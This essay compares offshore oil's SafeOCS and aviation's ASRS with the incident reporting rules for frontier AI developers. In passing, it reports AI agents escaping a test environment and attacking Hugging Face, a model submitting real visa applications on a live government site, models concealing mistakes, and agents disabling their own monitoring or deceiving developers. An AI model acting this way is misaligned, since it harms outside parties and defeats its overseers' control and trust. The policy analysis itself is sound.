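# Could offshore confidential near-miss reporting work for frontier AI?

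## How the offshore reporting system works

SafeOCS is a confidential reporting system for oil and gas work on the US Outer Continental Shelf, the submerged federal land beyond state coastal waters. The law requires companies to report failures of safety equipment through the system, and they also use it to report near misses voluntarily. The reports go to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), a federal statistical agency in the Department of Transportation, which publishes totals, rates and patterns but never individual reports. A US law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), bars BTS from using the reports for anything except statistics. The offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), sponsors the system but does not run it.

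The arrangement matters for AI because governments have begun to ask frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report their own failures. A developer that reports candidly to an authority that can fine it takes a risk. One remedy is to send the reports to a neutral steward, a body that holds and analyses them but neither regulates the companies that file them nor competes with them. BTS does this for offshore oil through SafeOCS. People who propose confidential reporting for AI have mostly argued from aviation, so the offshore comparison is largely untried.

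The system goes back to the 2010 explosion and oil spill at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. A single Interior Department agency, the Minerals Management Service, then leased offshore tracts, collected the revenue and enforced the safety rules. Schuler (2026) recounts in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that Interior dismantled the agency after the disaster and in 2011 gave safety enforcement to the new BSEE and leasing to a separate Bureau of Ocean Energy Management. The national commission on the spill recommended in 2011 that Interior develop more detailed reporting requirements for offshore incidents and near misses, to allow better tracking and stronger risk assessments.

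### Incident, near miss, confidential report

An incident is an event that caused harm or crossed a set safety limit, though the exact definition varies by law. Offshore operators must report incidents directly to BSEE, some immediately and others in writing, and SafeOCS does not change that duty. The reporting rules are in sections 250.187 to 250.190 of title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

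A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. BTS began with a wider definition. Its *Data Collection Program*, written to justify the new system before the launch, defines a near miss as an event "and/or condition" that could have led to loss, where only "a fortuitous break in the chain of events" prevented it. Under this definition, a corroded handrail might count even if nobody has leaned on it. Two industry commenters objected that not every hazard is a "condition" worth reporting. BTS kept the wording because reports of unsafe conditions had helped it explain causes in its other programmes, and because a narrow definition might discourage reporting.

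An anonymous report doesn't include the sender's name, whereas the recipient of a confidential report may know who sent it but has a duty to keep that secret. BSEE already accepted anonymous reports of violations and unsafe conditions, but BTS pointed out that BSEE could not guarantee as much secrecy as BTS could, because BSEE is subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records. Confidentiality also lets the recipient ask the reporter questions. The early SafeOCS took both kinds of report by making the name optional on its form. Workers who gave their names could agree to an interview of up to 45 minutes, in which a specialist would check that the report was genuine and fill in what was missing. BTS guessed that about 30 per cent of reporters would agree to one.

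### From workers' reports to company files

In August 2013, BSEE and BTS signed the agreement to build SafeOCS, according to BSEE's fact sheet *SafeOCS Confidential Reporting System* (2017). They modelled it on aviation's near-miss programmes. BTS had already developed similar systems for railway workers and the Washington transit authority.

Under the first design, individual workers on a platform would report a near miss soon after it happened, and their employer would not have to know. Companies disliked this from the start. *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data* (Collia and Moreau, 2019) gives the fullest account. Demetra Collia directed the BTS office behind the programme and Roland Moreau, a retired ExxonMobil safety manager, consulted for it, so this is an insiders' account that argues for the programme. They report that at public meetings in 2014 companies accepted the benefits but did not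 want to put the burden on individual employees, and proposed to supply the information themselves after verifying the details.

In written comments on the plan, one industry body argued that workers would not understand contributing factors or root causes, and two wanted BTS to tell a facility whenever somebody reported a near miss there. BTS rejected both points because its own specialists would do the causal analysis and a notice to the facility could expose the worker to retaliation. It also gave a still-valid reason for not relying on companies, which was that a company might send only what it considered significant, and BTS would never see the raw report. SafeOCS opened to near-miss reports from individuals in 2015.

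Within a few years, the voluntary side of the system nonetheless moved towards what the companies had asked for. In April 2016, BSEE and the Society of Petroleum Engineers held a summit with 62 representatives of 47 companies from inside and outside the oil industry. The participants widened the subject from near misses to any safety data people could learn from, and they aimed to add no further layer of reporting to what regulators and trade associations already expected. BTS then invited companies to test a shared database. Nine agreed, a mix of operators, drilling contractors and service firms. The pilot ended in June 2019, and the present voluntary programme grew out of it. An employee's report now normally reaches BTS through the employer's own safety database, although SafeOCS's *About ISD*, the programme's current description, still mentions individuals as a possible source.

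The compulsory part of SafeOCS began in 2016, when BSEE issued its Well Control Rule. BSEE needed an industry-wide store of equipment failure data and designated BTS to collect it. SafeOCS thus combines two kinds of reporting that began with different purposes.

### Two mandatory streams and a voluntary one

The first mandatory stream covers well control equipment, especially the blowout preventer (BOP), an assembly of valves and rams that must be able to seal a well if pressure gets out of control. The second covers safety and pollution prevention equipment (SPPE), mainly the valves that shut off the flow of oil and gas during production. The voluntary stream, Industry Safety Data, covers near misses, events that caused harm, and other information about hazards. The duties in the table come from eCFR's *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components?* and *What SPPE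 failure reporting procedures must I follow?*, as the two sections stood in August 2026.

| | Well control equipment | Safety and pollution prevention equipment | Industry Safety Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Mandatory: 30 CFR 250.730(c) | Mandatory: 30 CFR 250.803 | Voluntary: agreement with BTS |
| Subject | Equipment failures | Equipment failures | Near misses, harmful events, other hazards |
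| Written notice | Within 30 days of discovering and identifying the failure | Within 30 days of discovering and identifying the failure | As agreed |
| Failure analysis | Start within 90 days of the failure; finish within 120 days of starting | Complete within 120 days of the failure | No set duty |
| Recipients | Manufacturer, BSEE, and any third party that BSEE designates | Manufacturer, and BSEE or the third party that BSEE designates | BTS |

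The mandatory streams cover equipment failures, not near misses as such. Both sections define a failure as any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting its functional specification. An operator compares the equipment with this written standard and reports any shortfall, without having to judge how close the fault came to causing a disaster or whether luck was involved. Near misses, which are harder to judge, are reported through the voluntary stream.

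The operator must also report the failure to the manufacturer within 30 days. The maker of a faulty valve, for example, can then start correcting the design without waiting for BTS to publish anything. If the manufacturer changes the design, or the operator changes its operating or repair procedures because of the failure, the operator must report that change within 30 days as well. Much of the practical repair work can therefore happen outside the confidential system.

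### The path of a voluntary report

Suppose a crane on a drilling rig drops a load onto an empty stretch of deck and nobody is hurt. The drilling contractor and the oil company that hired the rig each log the event in their own safety database.

Either company must sign an agreement before it can send BTS anything. According to Collia and Moreau, the agreement in the pilot specified which kinds of event the company would submit, for which years and in what format, what it expected from BTS's review, and what rights it kept in the data. The company then uploads a file through an online portal with a two-factor login. Uploading the file this way also brings it under CIPSEA. The file can use whatever layout the company's own database produces. The pilot aimed to spare companies the work of reformatting, and Collia and Moreau both count its success in this as a main result.

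BTS analysts, with help from independent industry specialists, convert each entry into a common set of fields, using a codebook so that the crane event gets the same labels whichever company sent it. They also search for duplicates, such as the contractor's and the oil company's entries about the same dropped load. BTS merges these into one more comprehensive record (Collia and Moreau, 2020, *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data Program*). This prevents double counting and may also give BTS a better picture of the event than either company had alone.

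Access to that record depends on a person's role. BTS staff and the independent specialists read the detailed entries as the companies submitted them. BTS may also set up a data review team that includes people from the participating companies. These members see their own company's entries but only aggregated data from the others. Everyone on the team takes confidentiality training, signs a non-disclosure agreement and becomes an "agent" under CIPSEA, with the same criminal liability as a government employee. This lets BTS use the expertise of people from rival companies without showing them each other's reports.

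The data review team helps draft a report, which then goes to a disclosure review board. The board looks for anything that could identify a person or company, directly or by inference. For example, an unusual type of rig, a date and a rare kind of accident might together identify a company. In the pilot, the data review team also served as the disclosure review board, so the people who helped write the findings also judged whether they were safe to publish. Members who worked for companies had a strong incentive to catch passages that identified their employers, but also to object to passages that were merely embarrassing. BTS planned to separate the two memberships after the pilot. SafeOCS now says that BTS's technical staff handle disclosure review and that it brings in outside experts through ad hoc work groups.

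The board only makes recommendations. BTS's Confidentiality Officer alone decides whether to release a document, while the programme's director reviews the report and the head of BTS approves it. The crane event then appears publicly as part of a total count of dropped objects, in a report or on an online dashboard. The pilot's report, completed in 2019, covered events from 2014 to 2017. Companies can compare their own figures with the industry's, and BSEE sees the same aggregate figures as everyone else.

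### What CIPSEA protects

Congress first passed CIPSEA in 2002. Its main rules are now in section 3572 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. When an agency acquires information under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes, its officers, employees and agents may use it only for statistical purposes. They may disclose it in identifiable form for any other use only if the respondent (the person or organisation that supplied it) gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves, and no other law prohibits the disclosure. A statistical agency that also collects information for nonstatistical purposes must keep that information clearly separate and tell the public, before collecting it, that it could be used for those purposes.

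Anyone with authorised access who wilfully discloses the information, knowing the law forbids it, commits a class E felony. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The same penalty applies to an oil company's engineer who has served on a review team as an agent.

Collia and Moreau say that no government agency may demand a copy of a company's report, that courts cannot compel its release or admit it as evidence, and that it is exempt from FOIA requests. In their 2020 article, they add that source data are protected from subpoenas and legal discovery, the process by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Section 3572 does not mention any of these protections. They must rest either on its general ban on non-statistical use or on a separate confidentiality statute for BTS, which BTS cited in 2015 alongside the Confidential Information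 Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). This matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because a different steward could come under CIPSEA and still lack the BTS statute. A private steward could not come under CIPSEA by itself, because the Act's definitions tie the pledge to federal agencies and include employees of private organisations only as agents working under an agreement with one.

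The protection covers the reports that BTS receives, its working papers, and any investigation reports that companies submit as part of the record. It does not cover recommendations for preventive action or documents that BTS writes for the public. Section 3572 also does not give a company immunity for the event itself. If the dropped load had injured someone badly enough to trigger the ordinary incident rules, the operator would have had to tell BSEE. BSEE could then have investigated with its own powers, but it could not have asked BTS for the file.

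The consent exception is for cases where silence would be dangerous. When the system started, one commenter worried that a hazard might go uncorrected while BTS analysed it. BTS replied that if a report showed an imminent risk, it would quickly seek the reporter's consent to warn the facility or the whole industry. If the reporter refused, BTS might still be able to issue a warning in near real time by aggregating the information enough to hide the source. Without consent, it could not even tell a platform's owner that someone had reported a near miss there. When a company files the report, the company is the respondent and presumably decides whether to consent.

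### What the regulator still receives

BSEE does not see individual SafeOCS reports that are submitted voluntarily. Nor does it see those about safety and pollution prevention equipment, because section 250.803 directs operators to send them to the designated third party instead. However, at least according to the text of the regulation, BSEE does see some individual reports about well control equipment.

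Under section 250.730(c), an operator must send its failure notice, its failure analysis, and any notice of changed designs or procedures both to the head of BSEE's Office of Offshore Regulatory Programs and to any third party that BSEE designates. BSEE therefore gets its own copy with the company's name on it, and CIPSEA does not cover that copy because the operator did not submit it to a statistical agency. BTS's *SafeOCS Releases Updated Offshore Well Control Equipment Failure Reporting Form and Guidance* (2025) says that data operators submit to BTS "are protected from release to the public, BSEE, and other government agencies". This is accurate for BTS's copy, but the notice does not mention BSEE's, so an operator who read only that notice might not realise that a second copy was due. It is hard to tell how consistently operators send both.

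The double filing results from a policy dispute that has gone back and forth with changes of administration. Under BSEE's 2019 version of the rule, operators reported only to the designated third party. BSEE proposed changing this in 2022. Trade associations disagreed with the proposed changes to the paragraph in joint comments published by NOIA (2022), an offshore industry group, but BSEE went ahead in August 2023. In announcing the final rule, the Interior Department referred to "appropriate visibility over information and data critical to maintaining well integrity". BSEE had tried relying on a confidential intermediary for reports on the most safety-critical equipment it regulates, and decided that it wanted the reports as well.

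In February 2026 BSEE proposed to reverse itself. *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) would no longer require operators to send BSEE a copy of reports that a third party collects, and would give them 120 days instead of 90 to begin a failure analysis. BSEE argued that duplicates burden operators and that it would keep access to "equipment failure results and trends", which under CIPSEA could only mean aggregates. It did not argue that the second copy discourages candid reporting, although that is the usual reason for having a confidential steward. The burden looks slight, since BSEE estimated that the entire proposal would save the industry about $43,000 a year. Section 250.730 still required both copies on 11 August 2026. BSEE had amended the section that June, but in a separate rulemaking that incorporated outside documents by reference.

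BSEE decides, through ordinary rulemaking, how much of the mandatory reporting it receives directly. CIPSEA restricts BTS but does not stop BSEE from asking operators for the same facts. BSEE also has some control over the budget, since BTS recorded at the launch that BSEE reimbursed it for the cost of the work. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Interior Secretary signed an order in July 2026 reuniting BSEE with the leasing bureau in a new Marine Minerals Administration, which critics see as undoing a key reform made after Deepwater Horizon. When Interior announced the plan in April, it promised to keep all statutory authorities and protections in place during the transition. The order does not move BTS, which belongs to a different department.

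## What AI developers must or may report today

As of December 2026, California and the European Union legally require frontier AI developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has voluntary guidelines. A White House task force has also demanded disclosure and calls it an obligation, but has named no penalty for failing to disclose. Under all of these regimes, developers report under their own names to a public authority, and none of the regimes sends reports to a body that, like BTS, may use them only for statistics.

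### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

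- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

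Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) summarizes only the first three. The fourth, in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, matters most for near misses because it is the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed.

Catastrophic risk is still a narrow category. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes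 some risks, such as harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

Developers send reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. McGuireWoods (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under section 22757.13, the urgent notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police. The section requires every frontier developer to report, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes reporting as a duty of large developers. Only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report.

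The report can be short. According to the statutory text on CounselStack, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list doesn't include a cause, whereas an offshore operator whose valve fails must complete a failure analysis. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, and McGuireWoods notes that the Act protects whistleblowers who work for frontier developers.

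Large developers also send the office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must provide a confidential channel for these summaries and restrict access to staff who need to know. The summaries cover what a developer thinks might happen, so they don't replace near-miss reports.

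SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to report, makes false or misleading statements, or breaks the safety framework that the Act requires it to publish. An honest incident report could therefore show that the developer had broken its own framework. CIPSEA would prevent BTS from using a company's report against it.

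SB 53 comes closest to SafeOCS in the public reporting it requires. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the report goes to the Legislature and covers only incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report. The first report may have very few incidents to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said even this incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

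### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a wider reporting trigger. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Many near misses could have met that test.

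The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. CalMatters (2025) quoted a report in City & State New York that lawmakers would rewrite it "largely to align with California's language", and they passed the amendments in 2026. The main remaining difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office will also publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

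### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

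Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one person can be enough, and the model need not have escaped anyone's control. As in California, though, harm triggers the basic reporting duty.

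The Act itself doesn't give a number of days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which developers may sign as a way of showing that they comply. They run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
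| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

A signatory must report even when it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the result. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code calls for a root cause analysis, which makes it closer to the offshore equipment rules than SB 53 is. It mentions near misses only as supporting data to help explain a serious incident that has already occurred.

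According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, although California did not require a report. The Code's line on cybersecurity breaches may explain why. GovAI also points out that the EU regime does not require anyone to commission an independent investigation, nor does it require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not stop them from using a report for enforcement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office therefore has the role that BSEE has offshore, but it has no counterpart to BTS.

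### The federal key practices

The only US federal text that deals directly with near misses in AI is a voluntary set of ten "key practices" for companies that train and evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on 16 October 2026. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because President Trump has told the executive branch to use that term.

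The National Law Review sets out the two central definitions. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden text in a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event falls outside the definition.

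Neither definition requires injury or damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. An agent that switches off its own monitoring in a closed test could qualify, but SB 53 would cover it only if the agent used deception and the event showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

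Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and meet their existing legal duties, including cybersecurity reporting to CISA. After that, they should voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with two government centres: NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Finally, according to The Vanguard USA, developers should give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

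CAISSI and SISC do not regulate AI developers, so in that respect they resemble BTS more than BSEE. But the key practices come with no pledge like the one that binds BTS, and an intelligence agency has non-statistical uses for such reports.

Developers also have reason to worry about the records they keep. The key practices include preserving model weights, time-stamped logs, the agent's reasoning and the tool calls that safeguards rejected, and writing an after-action report before restarting. The National Law Review warns that the document does not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. It also predicts that courts and insurers will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, even though the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance.

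### The White House demand

A week before the key practices appeared, the White House had used much stronger language. On 4 October Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). On 8 October the AI developer Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's live website. The task force responded that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays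 this from the news site Axios and adds that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

The demand appears to have no legal force of its own. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the task force as a group of advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that two days later Clayton was still explaining why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. It would have had little reason to consider this if the 9 October statement had already created a duty.

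A developer may still be unwise to ignore the demand. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of its leaders heads the FTC, which can take companies to court. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The announcement stresses real-time monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI agents may do. It doesn't mention incident reporting, but prosecutors could still treat a concealed incident as a sign of a weak programme.

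The task force gave Michael the job of building the reporting process. Stan says the process is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. That scope is broader than the control incidents in the key practices. On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA. The task force had not announced a finished process by early December. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, or by about 12 February 2027 if the count began with the October meeting.

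Six technology companies signed a separate White House accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines set on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. None of the listed milestones concerns reporting incidents to the government.

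Michael's process could also change incident reporting in California. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose to follow the designated standard would satisfy the state's reporting duty, even if it sent its reports only to the federal government.

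Accounts of the November meeting differ on whether developers would get any legal protection for reporting. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed official. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks that overwhelm their defences, and CNA, citing the administration's own statement, refers to critical infrastructure providers. The narrower reading, in which relief would protect the victims of rogue agents but not the developers, has better support. On either reading, the recommendation is advice to agencies and would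 not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not settled the matter either. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would create liability but no duty to report. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A near-miss report could become evidence that the developer knew its agent could hack.

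The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed it. If both chambers do not pass it before the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Two other bills would address reporting directly. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. Trahan's party, the Democrats, takes control of both chambers in January, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

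### The regimes beside SafeOCS

| Regime | Recipient | Compulsion | Confidentiality | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOCS, equipment failures | BTS and the manufacturer; also BSEE for well control equipment | Mandatory | CIPSEA limits BTS's copy to statistical use; BSEE's copy has no such limit | Aggregates only |
| SafeOCS, near misses and other safety events | BTS | Voluntary | CIPSEA limits reports to statistical use | Aggregates only |
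| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Mandatory, with penalties for large developers | Exempt from public records requests; the state may share reports with other authorities | Yearly anonymised aggregate from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Mandatory from 1 January 2027 | No practice yet, because no reports are due before 2027 | Annual reports by the office |
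| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Mandatory; the Code's deadlines apply to its signatories | Officials must protect trade secrets but may use reports for enforcement | No regular aggregate report |
| Federal key practices | CAISSI and SISC | Voluntary | No pledge comparable to CIPSEA | Developers' own disclosures, where appropriate |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal officials, through a process still in preparation | Described as an obligation, with no stated penalty | Undecided | Undecided |

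## The case for confidential reporting to a body that cannot punish

The case for giving AI developers a neutral steward like BTS begins with a developer that has just discovered a failure, and most of the evidence for it comes from aviation.

### Why a developer might stay silent

A developer usually knows more about its own failures than anyone else. It has the logs, the instructions it gave the model and the staff who can explain what went wrong. Hoefer recounts that in the visa case, Anthropic wanted its model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The State Department received the forms but probably could not have known they came from a test. GovAI credits breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators with bringing recent incidents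 to light, but outsiders are less likely to notice a near miss that never left the developer's systems.

A candid report can hurt the company that writes it. A regulator can fine the company, a plaintiff can use the report to show that it knew of a danger, and a rival can learn how its models work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that people and companies in other industries often give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting. In one survey it cites, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded reports from legal discovery, although survey answers don't always match behaviour. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting by developers and users of AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting.

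A company with these worries can share less or write less down. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect a court to see them. Fewer records also give the company's own engineers less to learn from. Some developers publish their failures. In September 2026, Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* described six reports OpenAI had released on its models' misbehaviour, including cases where models concealed mistakes. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish and has set no timetable for the complex ones. A company that chooses its own disclosures can leave out those that would damage it most.

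A neutral steward removes part of this risk. If the steward cannot impose fines, and a law like CIPSEA bars it from sharing reports, filing one gives no information to regulators, plaintiffs or rivals. The facts may still come out some other way, and the developer has to trust the steward to keep the report confidential.

The steward can also compare reports from different companies. On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to FAA's *ASRS*, a NASA account, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach six weeks earlier. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. If agents at two AI developers get round the same kind of safeguard, the first developer to notice could likewise have no way to warn the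 other.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. NASA describes the programme as confidential and non-punitive from the start, but it received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Pilots did not trust the FAA. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces this distrust partly to an earlier study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

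The FAA turned to NASA, which had no power over pilots or airlines and wanted the data for its research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it, and it has received more than two million reports so far, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The change of recipient may not fully explain the number of reports, because the FAA also promoted its offer of immunity to pilots' organisations to win their support.

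In *Safe for Whom?* (CircleID, 2026), Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after he flew into the corner of some controlled airspace that a controller had told him to avoid. Another radio call had drowned out part of the instruction. Nobody was hurt, but the same misunderstanding could have been dangerous in busier skies.

To make a report, a pilot sends NASA a form with a detachable strip that carries his name. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The FAA gets both, with the names left in. For any other report, NASA may call the pilot with questions before it returns the strip to him, and it keeps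 no copy of the strip. It also deletes other details that could identify people, and NASA (2021) says it removes the identities of companies too.

The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot. It may still learn of the violation from someone else, such as the controller, and put it on record. Even then it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
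- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that he is unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- he can prove that he sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it

The returned strip gives him that proof, so the FAA does not need to ask NASA who has filed.

NASA publishes individual accounts after removing identifying details. Anyone can search them in an online database, and a monthly bulletin, CALLBACK, prints excerpts for pilots and controllers. NASA also alerts the FAA and others to specific hazards. In the system's first quarter, Billings, one of its founders, counted 1,464 reports and 130 alerts. NASA received responses to 108 of the alerts, and action was under way on 70.

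Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night with permission to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot had to ask at least three times before the controller told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report from the same area, so it alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there. Two reports were enough because they named the place and the altitude, details that a national total of altitude problems would have left out.

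### What SafeOCS does differently

| | ASRS | SafeOCS |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually reports | Individual pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics | Companies |
| Reporter's identity | NASA returns it and keeps no copy | BTS keeps it secret |
| Penalties for the event | The FAA waives some for the reporter | No immunity |
| Publication | Individual accounts without identities, as well as alerts and studies | Totals, rates and patterns |
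| What the regulator sees | Individual accounts without identities | Aggregates, plus BSEE's own copies of well control reports |

SafeOCS therefore offers companies less than ASRS offers pilots, because it protects only the report.

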